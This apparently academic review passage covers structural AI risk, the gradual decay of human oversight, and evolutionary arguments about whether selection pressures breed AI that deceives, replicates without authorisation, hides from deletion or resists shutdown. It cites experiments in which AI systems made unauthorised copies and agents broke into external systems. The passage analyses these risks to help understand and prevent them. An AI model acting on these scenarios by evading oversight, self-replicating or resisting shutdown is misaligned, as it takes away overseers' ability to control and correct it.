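The concept of structural risk has some weaknesses. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats it as essentially the same idea as Critch's robust agent-agnostic process, and warns that a category for risks whose structural causes are especially important would have vague boundaries. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah remarked that "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. But at Uber, identifiable engineers switched off the brake, and the pressure they were under explains their decision but doesn't settle whether they should have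 resisted.

AI researchers may miss these pressures because of how they simplify a problem. In 2019, Andrew Selbst and colleagues called several such mistakes "abstraction traps". One is to leave out the people who act on an algorithm's output. Another is to overlook how a new tool changes the organisation that adopts it.

Andrus and colleagues found that three fields of AI research each focus on a different danger: AI safety on extinction, fair machine learning on inequality, and human-in-the-loop autonomy on accidents. At an insurer, one team might check that the AI pursues the intended objective, another that it treats ethnic groups equally, and a third that a reviewer can take over smoothly. All three could report success in the same year that managers halve the number of reviewers. Andrus and colleagues recommend giving graduate students practical experience of public-interest problems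 so that they learn to question their own methods. This could help researchers choose a better boundary, but a list of traps cannot be used to predict which way a system will move.

### When everyone adapts

Researchers on human-AI coevolution, including Pedreschi and colleagues, study how people and AI change each other. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, distinguish three responses to a new AI system: people change their behaviour, institutions change their rules, and developers retrain other AI systems.

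Many learning algorithms assume that the environment stays the same, so that P(s′|s, a), the probability of moving to state s′ when the AI takes action a in state s, is fixed. Trivedi and colleagues replace P with P_π, which depends on the AI's whole policy, π, because others observe that policy and respond to it. The AI may then do worse in use than it did on historical data, a difference they call the train-test-deploy gap.

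For example, suppose 98 of every 100 past claims with a plumber's invoice were honest, so the AI learns to pay such claims immediately. People notice and submit 18 more dishonest claims with invoices for every 100 like the earlier ones. Now only 98 in 118, or 83 percent, are honest. An invoice has become a weaker sign of honesty because people responded to how the AI used it, even though the AI hasn't changed.

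Trivedi and colleagues want developers to reduce the gap by testing AI against people and systems that adapt, and by designing institutions alongside the technology. Ahmed, Anni and Rony warn in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) that fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, detailed explanations meant to help people check an AI's output can overload them and make them more likely to accept it. An insurer that attaches three pages of reasoning to every decision might end up with less careful review.

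Coevolution by itself doesn't imply drift. Trivedi and colleagues emphasise that a coupled system may have several stable outcomes, some much better than others. To predict which one the insurers will reach, a researcher would need to know what customers notice, what managers reward and how quickly each side adapts.

Hammond and colleagues focus on interactions between many AI agents. One risk factor they identify is network effects, in which connections between agents produce results that testing a single agent would not reveal. In an experiment, they had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and then answer factual questions about them. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 percent to less than 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. Losing about 6 percent of the remaining correct answers at each rewrite is enough to produce this fall. An insurance claim could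 become less accurate in the same way if a customer's AI assistant summarises the damage for the insurer's AI, which summarises it again for a repair company.

Fast connections can also cause feedback loops. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Researchers later concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but didn't cause it. The crash happened too quickly for human overseers to react, which is the danger of tight coupling that Perrow described.

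Selection pressure is another factor. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which AI agents played a game that rewards both cooperation and selfishness, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups started at around 70 percent and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60 percent. The same kind of selection led to different results depending on the model, so knowing how strong competition is would not be enough for the insurers to predict its effect.

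Hammond and colleagues suggest using a wider variety of models, introducing updates gradually and pausing interactions when behaviour crosses a set threshold. They exclude risks that arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, so their framework is more useful for a market full of connected claims agents than for one insurer's tired reviewers.

### Drift as a reachable state

Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, describes the gradual loss of oversight mathematically. The model is a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens collect in "places" and events called "transitions" move, add or remove them. Tokens can represent the number of review teams, an institution's reliance on AI, or the amount of training data that the AI's own decisions have influenced. A marking is a count of the tokens in every place. Designers declare some markings forbidden, and the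 system counts as responsible only if no sequence of permitted events leads to one of them:

Reach(N, M₀) ∩ M_bad = ∅

Here N is the net, M₀ is the starting marking, Reach(N, M₀) is the set of markings the system can reach from there, and M_bad is the set of forbidden markings. The equation requires that no reachable marking be forbidden.

Suppose an insurer starts with five review teams and may close one after any year with few corrections. It also forbids having fewer than two teams. After four such years it could have only one team left, even though every closure met the condition for closing a team. If the insurer may close a team only when it has at least three, it can never drop below two, whatever managers think of the AI's performance.

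Basir's most relevant example is a public agency that uses AI to score the risk of individual cases. Officers override the score less often because following it is quicker and supervisors treat it as standard practice. Fewer people appeal, managers move staff away from review, and the agency retrains the AI on records that its scores have influenced. Measured accuracy can improve while these changes happen.

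After enough rounds, the change becomes practically irreversible, so switching off the AI no longer restores the earlier situation. At the insurers, experienced reviewers would have left, and most recent claims records would reflect the AI's judgements.

Basir argues that if a forbidden state is reachable, sustained autonomous operation will eventually find a path to it. This doesn't follow without further assumptions, because reachability doesn't determine how likely the system is to reach the state, or how soon. If the chance of reaching it is 1 percent in the first year and halves every year after that, the total chance stays below 2 percent however long the system runs.

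Structural limits can also drift, because they are only as durable as the institutions behind them. In Basir's framework, legitimate governance can change the net itself, so a board that fears losing customers could vote to lower the minimum number of review teams.

### Do these frameworks predict anything?

Drift is easy to find after an accident. Rasmussen notes that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can go on strike simply by following them. An investigator can therefore nearly always find someone who broke a rule. Investigators can also nearly always find cost pressure, because almost every firm experiences it. Researchers who study only disasters don't see the firms that were under equal pressure and stayed safe. And if they treat every accident as confirmation that a system was drifting, and assume after every safe year that the accident just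 hasn't happened yet, no evidence could count against the theory.

Simulations don't remove this problem. Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026), in *Social Physics*, note that many combinations of parameters can make a simulated market reproduce the same observed patterns, so a good fit doesn't show that the mechanism is right. The historical evidence is slightly stronger. NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 after foam insulation struck its wing, and the investigators' findings were similar to those in the Challenger case. But Vaughan had taken part in the investigation, so it was not an independent test of her theory.

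A framework can be useful without predicting when an accident will happen or what will trigger it. Every safety plan depends on assumptions, for example that reviewers catch nine out of ten wrongful refusals. Rasmussen proposes a "live" risk analysis, in which people collect data during operation and check whether such assumptions still hold. They can do this without forecasting how managers will behave.

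Several early signs of drift are measurable. Those Basir lists include falling override rates, fewer appeals, smaller audit samples and more training data shaped by the AI's own decisions. Hammond and colleagues would track the number of interactions between people, between people and AI, and between AI systems, as well as how central AI has become to the network.

These signs can be ambiguous. Suppose reviewers used to overturn 8 percent of the AI's decisions and now overturn 2 percent. The AI may have improved, or it may make as many mistakes as before while reviewers catch only a quarter as many. The insurer could find out by giving reviewers test claims on which the AI's decision is known to be wrong. If reviewers still catch nearly all of these errors, the AI has probably improved, but if they miss most of them, oversight has decayed.

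Such tests could also show that Rasmussen's account is wrong. It implies that reviewers will miss more planted errors when cost pressure rises, possibly well before customers complain. If researchers followed many insurers and found no such relationship, they would have good reason to reject the account for this industry. Basir's paper is conceptual and has no data on whether its warning signs come before harm, so for now those signs are reasons to investigate rather than forecasts.

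The frameworks recommend different remedies largely because they draw the system's boundary in different places.

| Framework | What it includes | What moves | What pushes it | Main remedy | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration to the boundary | All levels from government to daily work | Working practices | Cost and effort | Make the limit visible | Market share moving between firms |
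| Normalisation of deviance | One organisation and its contractors | The accepted standard | Schedules and past success | Keep a fixed standard for comparison | When a standard should change |
| Tight coupling | Connected parts and their operators | A failure, as it spreads | Speed, complexity and lack of slack | Add delays and slack | A reliable measure of coupling |
| Safety control structure | Everyone who sets or enforces limits | The quality of control | Poor feedback and outdated beliefs | Repair information and authority | Whether the limits are the right ones |
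| Structural risk | Competitors and their shared environment | Incentives | Rivalry and new technology | Collective rules | Clear boundaries and individual blame |
| Abstraction traps | The algorithm and its social setting | The researcher's view of the problem | Habits of simplification | Broader training | A mechanism of drift |
| Human-AI coevolution | People, institutions and algorithms | Behaviour on all sides | Mutual adaptation | Test against others who adapt | Which outcome to expect |
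| Multi-agent risk factors | Networks of AI agents and their users | Errors, connections and dispositions | Selection and feedback | Monitor the network and vary the models | Harm that a single AI can cause |
| Reachability | The institution and its procedures | Accumulated reliance and lost capacity | Repeated, permitted steps | Block paths to forbidden states | Likelihood and timing |

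## Does it help that humans do the selecting?

In each of these frameworks, people still take the decisive steps. A manager closes a review team, an officer stops overriding a score, or a board votes for a lower minimum. Evolutionary thinkers disagree about whether this makes the outcome safer. Some expect competition to produce AI that spreads at people's expense, no matter who approves each step. Others point to dogs, many of which became gentle because people chose which ones could breed.

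### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI development already meets Lewontin's conditions for selection, and that competition determines which traits spread. A firm that lets its AI act with less supervision gets more done, so its rivals do the same. Companies and governments then adopt the agents that are most effective against their rivals, and Hendrycks expects these agents to deceive, seek power and have few moral constraints. He calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system persist and spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system has feelings or malice.

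Animals also cooperate, but mainly with relatives or with partners who can return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that kinship or reciprocity would protect people from AI far more capable than they are. Such AI would not be related to people and might need nothing they could offer. It could also go through many generations within one human generation.

### Domestication and Darwinian spaces

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, they inherit their temperament, and some leave more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek, because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks shows AI is subject to selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, but that his conclusion holds only for blind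 selection, in which nobody chooses.

To separate the two, they use a framework from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who places each evolving population in a "Darwinian space". One axis measures how faithfully offspring copy their parents. Another measures whether small changes in a trait bring small changes in success, so that a population can improve gradually. A third measures how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck. Populations that score high on axes like these are the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution. Marginal cases include empires, which may outgrow their neighbours but have no distinct offspring, and most computer viruses, which copy themselves without varying.

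AI models differ from the clear cases of natural selection. Animals inherit their genes mostly from their parents, whereas a developer can borrow from a rival's model or replace a whole design. Above all, developers have some idea of what a change will do, and they choose which versions to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider this choice more important than the source of the variation. Even random variants serve a breeder's purposes if the breeder decides which ones survive.

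Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication is who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. People decided to build and release GPT-5; it did not come from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. AI would "go feral" if it copied itself without human supervision and the copies varied and competed for computing time or money. Boudry and Friederich expect that many generations of this would produce AI that resists attempts to switch it off. They disagree with Hendrycks about whether market competition amounts to this kind of selection.

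A population's place in Darwinian space describes how it changes, but not whether the change is good for anyone. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that an army that selects AI for lethality has domesticated it in their technical sense. Whether human selection helps therefore depends on what the people selecting want and whether they can get it.

### Breeders who compete

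Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power as evidence that a competitive market can favour safety. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, who care about safety. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, although its critics had expected rival operators to cut corners.

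These industries have strict regulators, and their worst failures are hard to hide. Boudry and Friederich make their conclusion conditional on regulation, liability and customers who care about safety. An insurer's customer may never find out that a refusal was wrongful, so competition between insurers lacks part of what made flying safer.

Breeders also change traits they never meant to change. *Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals* describes Darwin's distinction between "methodical" selection for traits people want and "unconscious" selection, in which other traits evolve unintentionally in captivity. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous because breeding had reactivated a dormant gene. They use the example to show that breeders have always worked without understanding the mechanism, but it also shows that doing so can produce dangerous traits.

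Suppose an insurer tries 100 versions of its claims AI, and 10 of them word refusals so discouragingly that customers with valid claims give up. The insurer finds and discards 8 of the 10 in testing, so only 2 of the remaining 92 have the harmful trait. But if it then installs the version with the fewest complaints, it will probably install one of those 2, because customers who give up are less likely to complain. The insurer will build its next versions on that one, even though people made every choice and none of them wanted the trait.

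Competition can also keep breeders from getting the AI they want, even when they know exactly what that is. Most insurers, the breeders here, may prefer a careful AI. But if customers' choices make the insurers with a hasty AI grow faster, the hasty AI gains market share, just as the insurers without reviewers did, although no insurer has changed its preference.

Boudry and Friederich's argument still counts strongly against the prediction that AI will become selfish. The discouraging AI has no drive to survive and does only what the insurer's score rewards. Domestication makes a hostile AI less likely, but it doesn't prevent drift.

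### The exchange in PNAS

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, PNAS, April 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Tierra, a program in which pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is a small ecosystem of this kind. Such systems have produced parasites, deception and arms races, as Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026).

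The two sides classify some current research differently. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model rewrite one of them, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Müller and colleagues think it brings AI closer to an ecosystem. Boudry regards it as breeding, because people chose the tests that largely determine which agents leave offspring.

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with dogs is falsely reassuring. Farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't help an animal escape human control, whereas developers select for cognitive ability, which might help an AI do so. Boudry answers that chess programs have long been better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. But a chess program can only make legal moves, while an agent that works on real computers can get past an obstacle in ways nobody intended, as OpenAI's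 agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Selecting agents that finish their tasks may therefore also favour agents that can get past obstacles in this way.

AI also has more than one breeder. Müller and colleagues, whom Boudry quotes, point out that hobbyists and competitors copy and modify openly available models. Platforms may favour versions that hold people's attention, and attackers favour versions that help them attack. Boudry replies that dogs and crops had thousands of breeders too, whose different tastes led to different breeds. That prevents a uniform outcome only if breeders are free to follow their tastes, and firms competing for the same customers may all need the same trait. Boudry compares AI that hooks its users to cigarettes, and attributes the harm to human profit-seeking rather than blind evolution. Boudry thereby concedes a lot about coupled systems, because people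 designed cigarettes at every stage and cigarettes still harm the people who buy them.

In July 2026, PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's criticism and a reply. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even controlled breeding can fail because people will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophes. If a claims AI makes a disastrous error once in 100,000 claims, a test of 10,000 claims has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. An insurer that settles a million claims a year would then see about ten such errors a year.

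Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), responds that dog breeders also judged animals by their outward traits. He adds that language models only appear to deceive, because a deployed model's future propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. This is doubtful when developers keep or replace models according to how users react. The insurer's discouraging AI stays in use because customers don't complain, so misleading them affects whether later versions inherit the trait, even though the AI intends nothing. Boudry's point that developers retrain models in which they find deception is more convincing, but this doesn't remove deception that they fail to find.

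Müller and colleagues discuss how close AI is to going feral. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which AI systems exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve. For an ecosystem to develop, the copies would also have to survive outside the experiment, vary, and pass on their differences over many generations. Developers still decide which models to train, and new models do not descend from escaped copies.

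If AI did go feral, trying to remove it could select for variants that are harder to remove. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of the PNAS paper by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. Suppose there are a million copies of a feral program and 100 copies of a variant that hides better. Each sweep by defenders deletes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only 90 percent of the variants, and the survivors multiply twentyfold before the next sweep. After four rounds of deletion and regrowth, 3,200 copies remain, half of them variants, and the total then starts to rise. Müller and colleagues want complete human control over AI reproduction, although in this example deleting slightly more than 95 percent of each type in every sweep would outpace the regrowth.

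Boudry expects a lasting arms race instead of a catastrophe. Defenders have contained computer viruses for decades, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But a parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, so the comparison holds only while feral AI depends on people to maintain its hardware and electricity. Still, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, as do Müller and colleagues, so they disagree more about urgency than about what to forbid.

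They also lack an agreed way to tell when a system has stopped resembling breeding and started resembling an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds, and propose assessing the whole system in which an agent operates for its capacity to evolve. This assessment could replace some of the argument about analogies with evidence about who copies what, and how often.

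### Could people and AI become one unit of selection?

Both sides in PNAS treat AI as the thing that evolves, but Rainey and Hochberg, in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), ask whether people and AI could become parts of a single unit that survives or disappears as a whole. Biologists call this an evolutionary transition in individuality, in which entities that were once independent come to reproduce together. For example, the cells of animals and plants began with two microbes, an archaeon that gave rise to the nucleus and a bacterium that became the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy.

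In the partnership that Rainey and Hochberg imagine, people would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would process information. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists the early mechanisms they see. AI already influences people's choice of partners and careers, people and AI shape each other, and people increasingly depend on AI for memory and decisions. But dependence alone doesn't create a new individual. People also depend on electricity, but they don't inherit a particular electricity supply from their parents.

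The pair would also need offspring that resemble it. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines a society that requires everyone to carry an AI device and gives each child a copy of the algorithms on the parents' devices. Children would then resemble their parents in their genes and their AI, and human-AI pairs that worked well could leave more descendants. At first, only the society's rules would hold the pairs together. Rainey calls this arrangement scaffolding.

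Rainey describes a bacterial experiment that shows how scaffolding works. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell grew red and green strains of the same bacterium together in 60 wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and used each of the other 30 to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the green strain took over because it grew faster. When they kept the communities closest to an equal mix, both strains persisted through 35 rounds. Selection between communities overcame selection within them, even though the bacteria could not reproduce as a mixed community on their own.

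Those 35 rounds took ten weeks. At 25 years each, 35 human generations would take 875 years. Rainey called such transitions "imminently realizable". That may be true of the rules that would start one, but human biology would adapt much more slowly.

Rainey considers three routes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). "Autogenic" means one partner originates within the other's lineage, as AI does because people make it.

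In the route closest to present practice, AI persists without reproducing. Developers retrain it, the improvements accumulate, and the AI changes which people do well. This could affect human evolution, but it produces no lineage of human-AI pairs. It would come closer to producing one if institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system.

Another route requires AI lineages that reproduce, vary and evolve on their own. People would have to form lasting partnerships with them, as different species do in symbiosis. Their interests could diverge, so the partners would need ways to punish cheating or switch partners. Schönfeldt notes in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* that it is still unclear how people and replicating AI could enter such a process.

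Rainey's clearest candidate for natural selection acting on human-AI pairs is AI that children inherit from their parents. This would require a stable rule for passing the AI on, and the pairs would have to differ in ways that affect how many descendants they leave. Parents already pass on devices, accounts and settings, but Rainey regards this as cultural transmission. No society has a rule that would make it inheritance at the level of the pair.

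Firms might offer a faster path, since they don't have to wait for children to grow up. They vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. Rainey suggests this could change if a company's routines, knowledge, training and decision rules became part of a portable AI system. An insurer could then open a branch abroad by installing its claims AI, which would train new staff to work as the old staff do. If successful branches gave rise to more branches like themselves, competition would act on the staff and the AI together.

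It is debatable whether such a branch would count as an evolutionary individual. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) treats a social entity as a unit of selection in this strict sense only if it reproduces autonomously. The branch would not meet that condition, because the insurer's head office would still decide when to open one. Rainey would answer that outside control can start the process, as the experimenters' transfers did for the bacteria. The branch already qualifies under the looser definition, in which a unit of selection is whatever people keep, copy or drop.

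Rainey calls the analysis of human-AI relations speculative and offers no data on firms that reproduce in this way. The Max Planck Society's summary, *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), emphasises that the paper sets out conditions for recognising a transition but doesn't predict one.

If it happened, people would not necessarily be in charge. The bacterium that became the mitochondria lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus, and Rainey warns that people could end up in a similar position even though they created AI. A firm of this kind would hire, train and keep people based on how well they followed the AI's routines. Hochberg is less worried, and told the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier transitions also reduced autonomy but led to more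 complex and stable forms of life. But a stable firm can treat its staff in ways they would reject on reflection. Unlike mitochondria, employees can leave, which limits how far a firm can select them for compliance as long as other employers work differently.

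## What does a mathematical model of humans and AI evolving together predict?

In 1863, the writer Samuel Butler guessed that machines would need humans and so would treat them kindly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) turns this guess into a mathematical model. In the model, AI behaviour affects how fast the human population grows, and people's responses affect how fast AI multiplies. People can stop supporting an AI that does nothing for them, just as employees can leave a firm that treats them badly. Dependence on people can then favour AI that helps them, but only if people accurately direct their support to that AI and it can't easily do without them.

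### Lineages, actions and shocks

The individual in the mathematical model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference AI model. Instances with the same inherited policy, such as the copies of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes between a few months and a year. An instance earns money and attention, and the instances these support in the next cycle are its offspring.

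In each generation, an instance takes one of two actions. The aligned action provides a service to people, such as maintaining infrastructure, and uses up a fraction c of what the instance earns. With the self-directed action, the instance puts all of its earnings into replication. A lineage's policy is its probability f of taking the aligned action. Because a lineage has a great many instances that choose independently, f is also the share of its instances that take the aligned action.

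Suppose several insurers rent copies of the same claims AI. If one copy spends a tenth of its earnings telling customers about claims they missed, it has less money left to fund new copies. Customers who are better off may buy more insurance, but this helps every claims AI, including those that never told customers about missed claims. Shared benefits like this can't make alignment spread, because the helpful lineage needs an advantage that its rivals don't get.

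In the model, it can gain this advantage after a shock that hits every instance at once, such as a fault in shared weights, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown. Each generation has a probability p of such a shock. People then restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The targeting accuracy s is one half if people restore instances at random, and 1 if they restore all the aligned instances and no others. After a faulty update, for example, insurers might restore only the instances that had served customers well.

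In a normal generation, a self-directed instance has m offspring and an aligned one has m(1 − c). After a shock, an instance that people restore has h_H offspring. If the AI can also recover without people, every instance has h_A more.

### Why selection favours expected log growth

Because growth compounds, the average growth factor is a poor guide to which lineage will win. Suppose a lineage triples in good generations and shrinks to a tenth of its size in bad ones, and the two are equally common. Its average growth factor is 1.55, but after one good and one bad generation it is at 30 percent of its original size. Expected log growth is a better guide because logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition. The lineage with the highest expected log growth eventually outnumbers its rivals by any given factor. Even if a lineage's expected log growth is only 0.01 per generation below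 a rival's, it will typically be 37 percent as large after 100 generations if both start at the same size.

The simplest case is the example from Brennan and colleagues, in which a line of AI agents did best with 80 percent on the task and 20 percent following a rule. In a companion paper, Lo and Zhao prove that a lineage in this situation grows fastest when its mix of actions matches the odds. If the mix differs from the odds, the lineage loses growth roughly in proportion to the square of the difference. The Kelly criterion, a 1956 rule for gamblers, uses the same mathematics. A gambler who always stakes everything on the horse more likely to win sooner or later loses everything, so it is better to spread the money.

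In the model of humans and AI, expected log growth is

I(f) = p log[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f r h_H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)]

where r = 2s − 1 is the gap between an aligned instance's chance of restoration and a self-directed one's. The bracket after p is the lineage's average number of offspring per instance in a shock, and the bracket after 1 − p is the same average in a normal generation.

This example uses p = 0.02, c = 0.10, s = 0.95, h_H = 1, h_A = 0 and m = 1.5. After 100 generations with two shocks, a mixed lineage with 14.6 percent aligned action is 3.1 times as large as a wholly self-directed one and about 260 times as large as a wholly aligned one. The self-directed lineage has a higher average growth factor than the mixed one (1.471 against 1.452), but it ends up smaller because only 5 percent of its instances survive each shock, compared with 18 percent in the mixed lineage.

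### How much alignment does selection favour?

The best share is the one at which a little more aligned action would gain as much in shocks as it loses in normal generations. Setting the slope of I(f) to zero gives

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

The share is 0 if the formula gives a negative number, and 1 if it gives a number above 1. The formula applies when people target better than at random and give AI no rewards between shocks. The yield m cancels out.

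In Lo and Zhao's model, the hedge, p/c, is the value of alignment as insurance. It rises when shocks are frequent and falls when helping people takes a lot of resources. The leakage, (1 − p)(1 − s)/r, comes from help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake. A lineage gains less from helping people if it is protected anyway. The substitution term, (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r, reflects the AI's ability to recover alone. Only the ratio of the AI's restoration capacity to people's matters, so people can lose influence either because AI becomes more capable or because people become less capable.

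With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, the terms work out as follows.

| Targeting accuracy (s) | Own capacity relative to human capacity (h_A/h_H) | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Aligned share (f*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20.0% | 0% | 0% | 20.0% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 20.0% | 5.4% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 20.0% | 5.4% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.134 or more | 20.0% | 5.4% | 14.6% or more | 0% |
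| 0.855 or less | 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% or more | 0% | 0% |

Even in the best case, with perfect targeting and full dependence on people, four fifths of the AI's activity is self-directed. Small imperfections quickly reduce the aligned share. At a targeting accuracy of 0.855, people restore aligned instances 5.9 times as often as self-directed ones, but selection still favours no alignment at all because shocks are rare. Alignment puts a lineage at a disadvantage in 49 normal generations for every shock in which it helps. Even with perfect targeting, no alignment survives once the AI's own capacity to recover reaches about 20 percent of people's capacity to restore it.

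People can do much better by rewarding aligned AI in normal generations too, with money, data or hardware. Let B be the reward as a fraction of an instance's normal yield. If rB is at least c, selection favours full alignment, however rare shocks are. With s = 0.95 and c = 0.10, the reward must be at least about 11 percent. A reward of 5 percent raises the aligned share from 14.6 to 31 percent. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, under which selection favours helping relatives if relatedness times benefit exceeds cost. Here, accurate targeting takes the place of relatedness.

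### AI that needs people less

A lineage can also invest its yield in recovering without people, for example by paying for backups on computers it controls. Lo and Zhao assume that each unit invested this way provides ζ units of restoration after a shock. A unit invested in serving people provides r h_H/c units, which is 9 when s = 0.95, c = 0.10 and h_H = 1.

The lineage does best by serving people and investing nothing while ζ is below 9, and by investing and serving nobody once ζ is above 9. At the switching point, either strategy uses about 1.5 percent of the lineage's yield for protection, but only the first benefits people. An observer who saw alignment hold steady while backup technology improved would have no warning of the switch.

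AI's dependence on people can weaken without any new technology if the total help people can give is limited. Suppose s = 0.95 and h_A/h_H = 0.1, which makes the aligned share 3.7 percent. If the number of AI instances grows by slightly more than a third while people's total capacity stays the same, each instance gets less help from people, h_A/h_H rises above 0.134, and the aligned share falls to zero.

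Whether alignment returns depends on whether AI can keep growing without human help. With m = 1.5 and a shock in 5 percent of generations, a self-directed lineage that keeps half its instances in each shock typically grows by about 42 percent a generation on its own. Its numbers rise without limit, and alignment eventually disappears for good. If only 3 in 10,000 instances survive a shock without help, the population can't outgrow human support for long because shocks keep cutting it back. In the simulation, alignment returned each time.

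The dilution result holds only when helping one instance leaves less help for the others. This is true of engineers who repair machines one at a time, but a software patch can fix every copy at once.

### Who pays for the targeting?

Finding out which instances helped people takes effort. Lo and Zhao divide people into targeters, who make this effort, and others, who restore AI at random. Each type passes on its habit to its descendants. If aligned AI benefits everyone equally, it is what economists call a public good, something people can enjoy without contributing to it. Targeters then grow more slowly than the others, because only targeters make the effort, and they gradually disappear. Alignment then disappears too.

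Targeters can survive if they keep some of the benefit for themselves, but only above a critical mass, the share of people targeting at which this private benefit just offsets the burden of targeting. With p = 0.02, c = 0.10, AI that depends fully on people and targeters who are 95 percent accurate, more than 79 percent of people must target before selection favours any alignment. Until then, targeters bear the burden and gain nothing. Beyond that point, more targeting brings more alignment, which makes targeting more worthwhile. The critical mass is therefore above 79 percent in this case. It falls as AI matters more in people's lives, but targeting may die out before AI matters enough.

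Insurers could face the same problem within a single human generation. An insurer that pays to investigate which copies served customers well improves the AI that its rivals also rent. An industry body or a regulator could split the cost among insurers, but the model contains no such institutions. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) includes them, and finds that governance stabilises a mutually beneficial relationship, while unlimited coupling and steps that people can't reverse endanger it. Including governance in a model doesn't explain why anyone would keep paying for it, which is the same problem targeters face.

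### Is the selected alignment enough for people?

Selection favours the share of aligned action that is best for AI lineages, which may be less than people need. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows at the rate

γ_H + Λ(ν)[fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋]

Here γ_H is the growth rate without AI, ν is the number of AI instances per person, and Λ(ν) is people's exposure to AI, which rises with ν. The benefit of aligned activity is β₊ and the harm of self-directed activity is β₋.

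If exposure can rise without limit, a human population facing ever more AI survives only if the aligned share of AI activity is above β₋/(β₊ + β₋). This threshold is 50 percent when aligned activity helps people as much as self-directed activity harms them, compared with the 20 percent in the best case above. A share of 20 percent is enough only if the help is more than four times as strong as the harm. The conditions for survival are therefore stricter than the conditions for some AI activity to be aligned. For example, if people need an aligned share of 10 percent and target perfectly, the AI's own capacity to recover must stay below about 10 percent of theirs, instead of 20 percent.

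When the share is too small, the outcome depends on whether AI can sustain itself. If AI can outgrow people without their help, it keeps multiplying while the human population shrinks towards zero. If a smaller population is also less able to restore AI, the substitution term grows, which lowers alignment when people need more of it.

If AI can't recover without people, however, each shock cuts the AI population more deeply as the human population shrinks. People's exposure then falls, so the harm eases and their numbers recover. Lo and Zhao prove that under these conditions, and with an upper limit on exposure, the human population can't dwindle to zero even if alignment is too low. In one simulation, the selected share was 20 percent, but people needed 32 percent. The human population declined and the AI population collapsed. Once people were numerous again, the AI population also began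 to grow.

This protection is limited. The proof rules out a decline to zero but not repeated crashes close to zero, and the model has no minimum population below which a society stops working. It also assumes that the AI can't make shocks less frequent.

With self-sufficient AI, the outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao simulated a case in which the aligned share began below the 32 percent that people needed, but rose as a growing human population became better able to restore AI. In one run, five shocks during the first human generation slowed the AI's growth, the share passed 32 percent in the fourth generation, and both populations kept growing. In another run, with only one shock in the first generation, AI multiplied faster and people declined before the share could reach 32 percent. The share passed 32 percent within ten human generations in 52 percent of 1,000 runs.

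### Penalties and appearances

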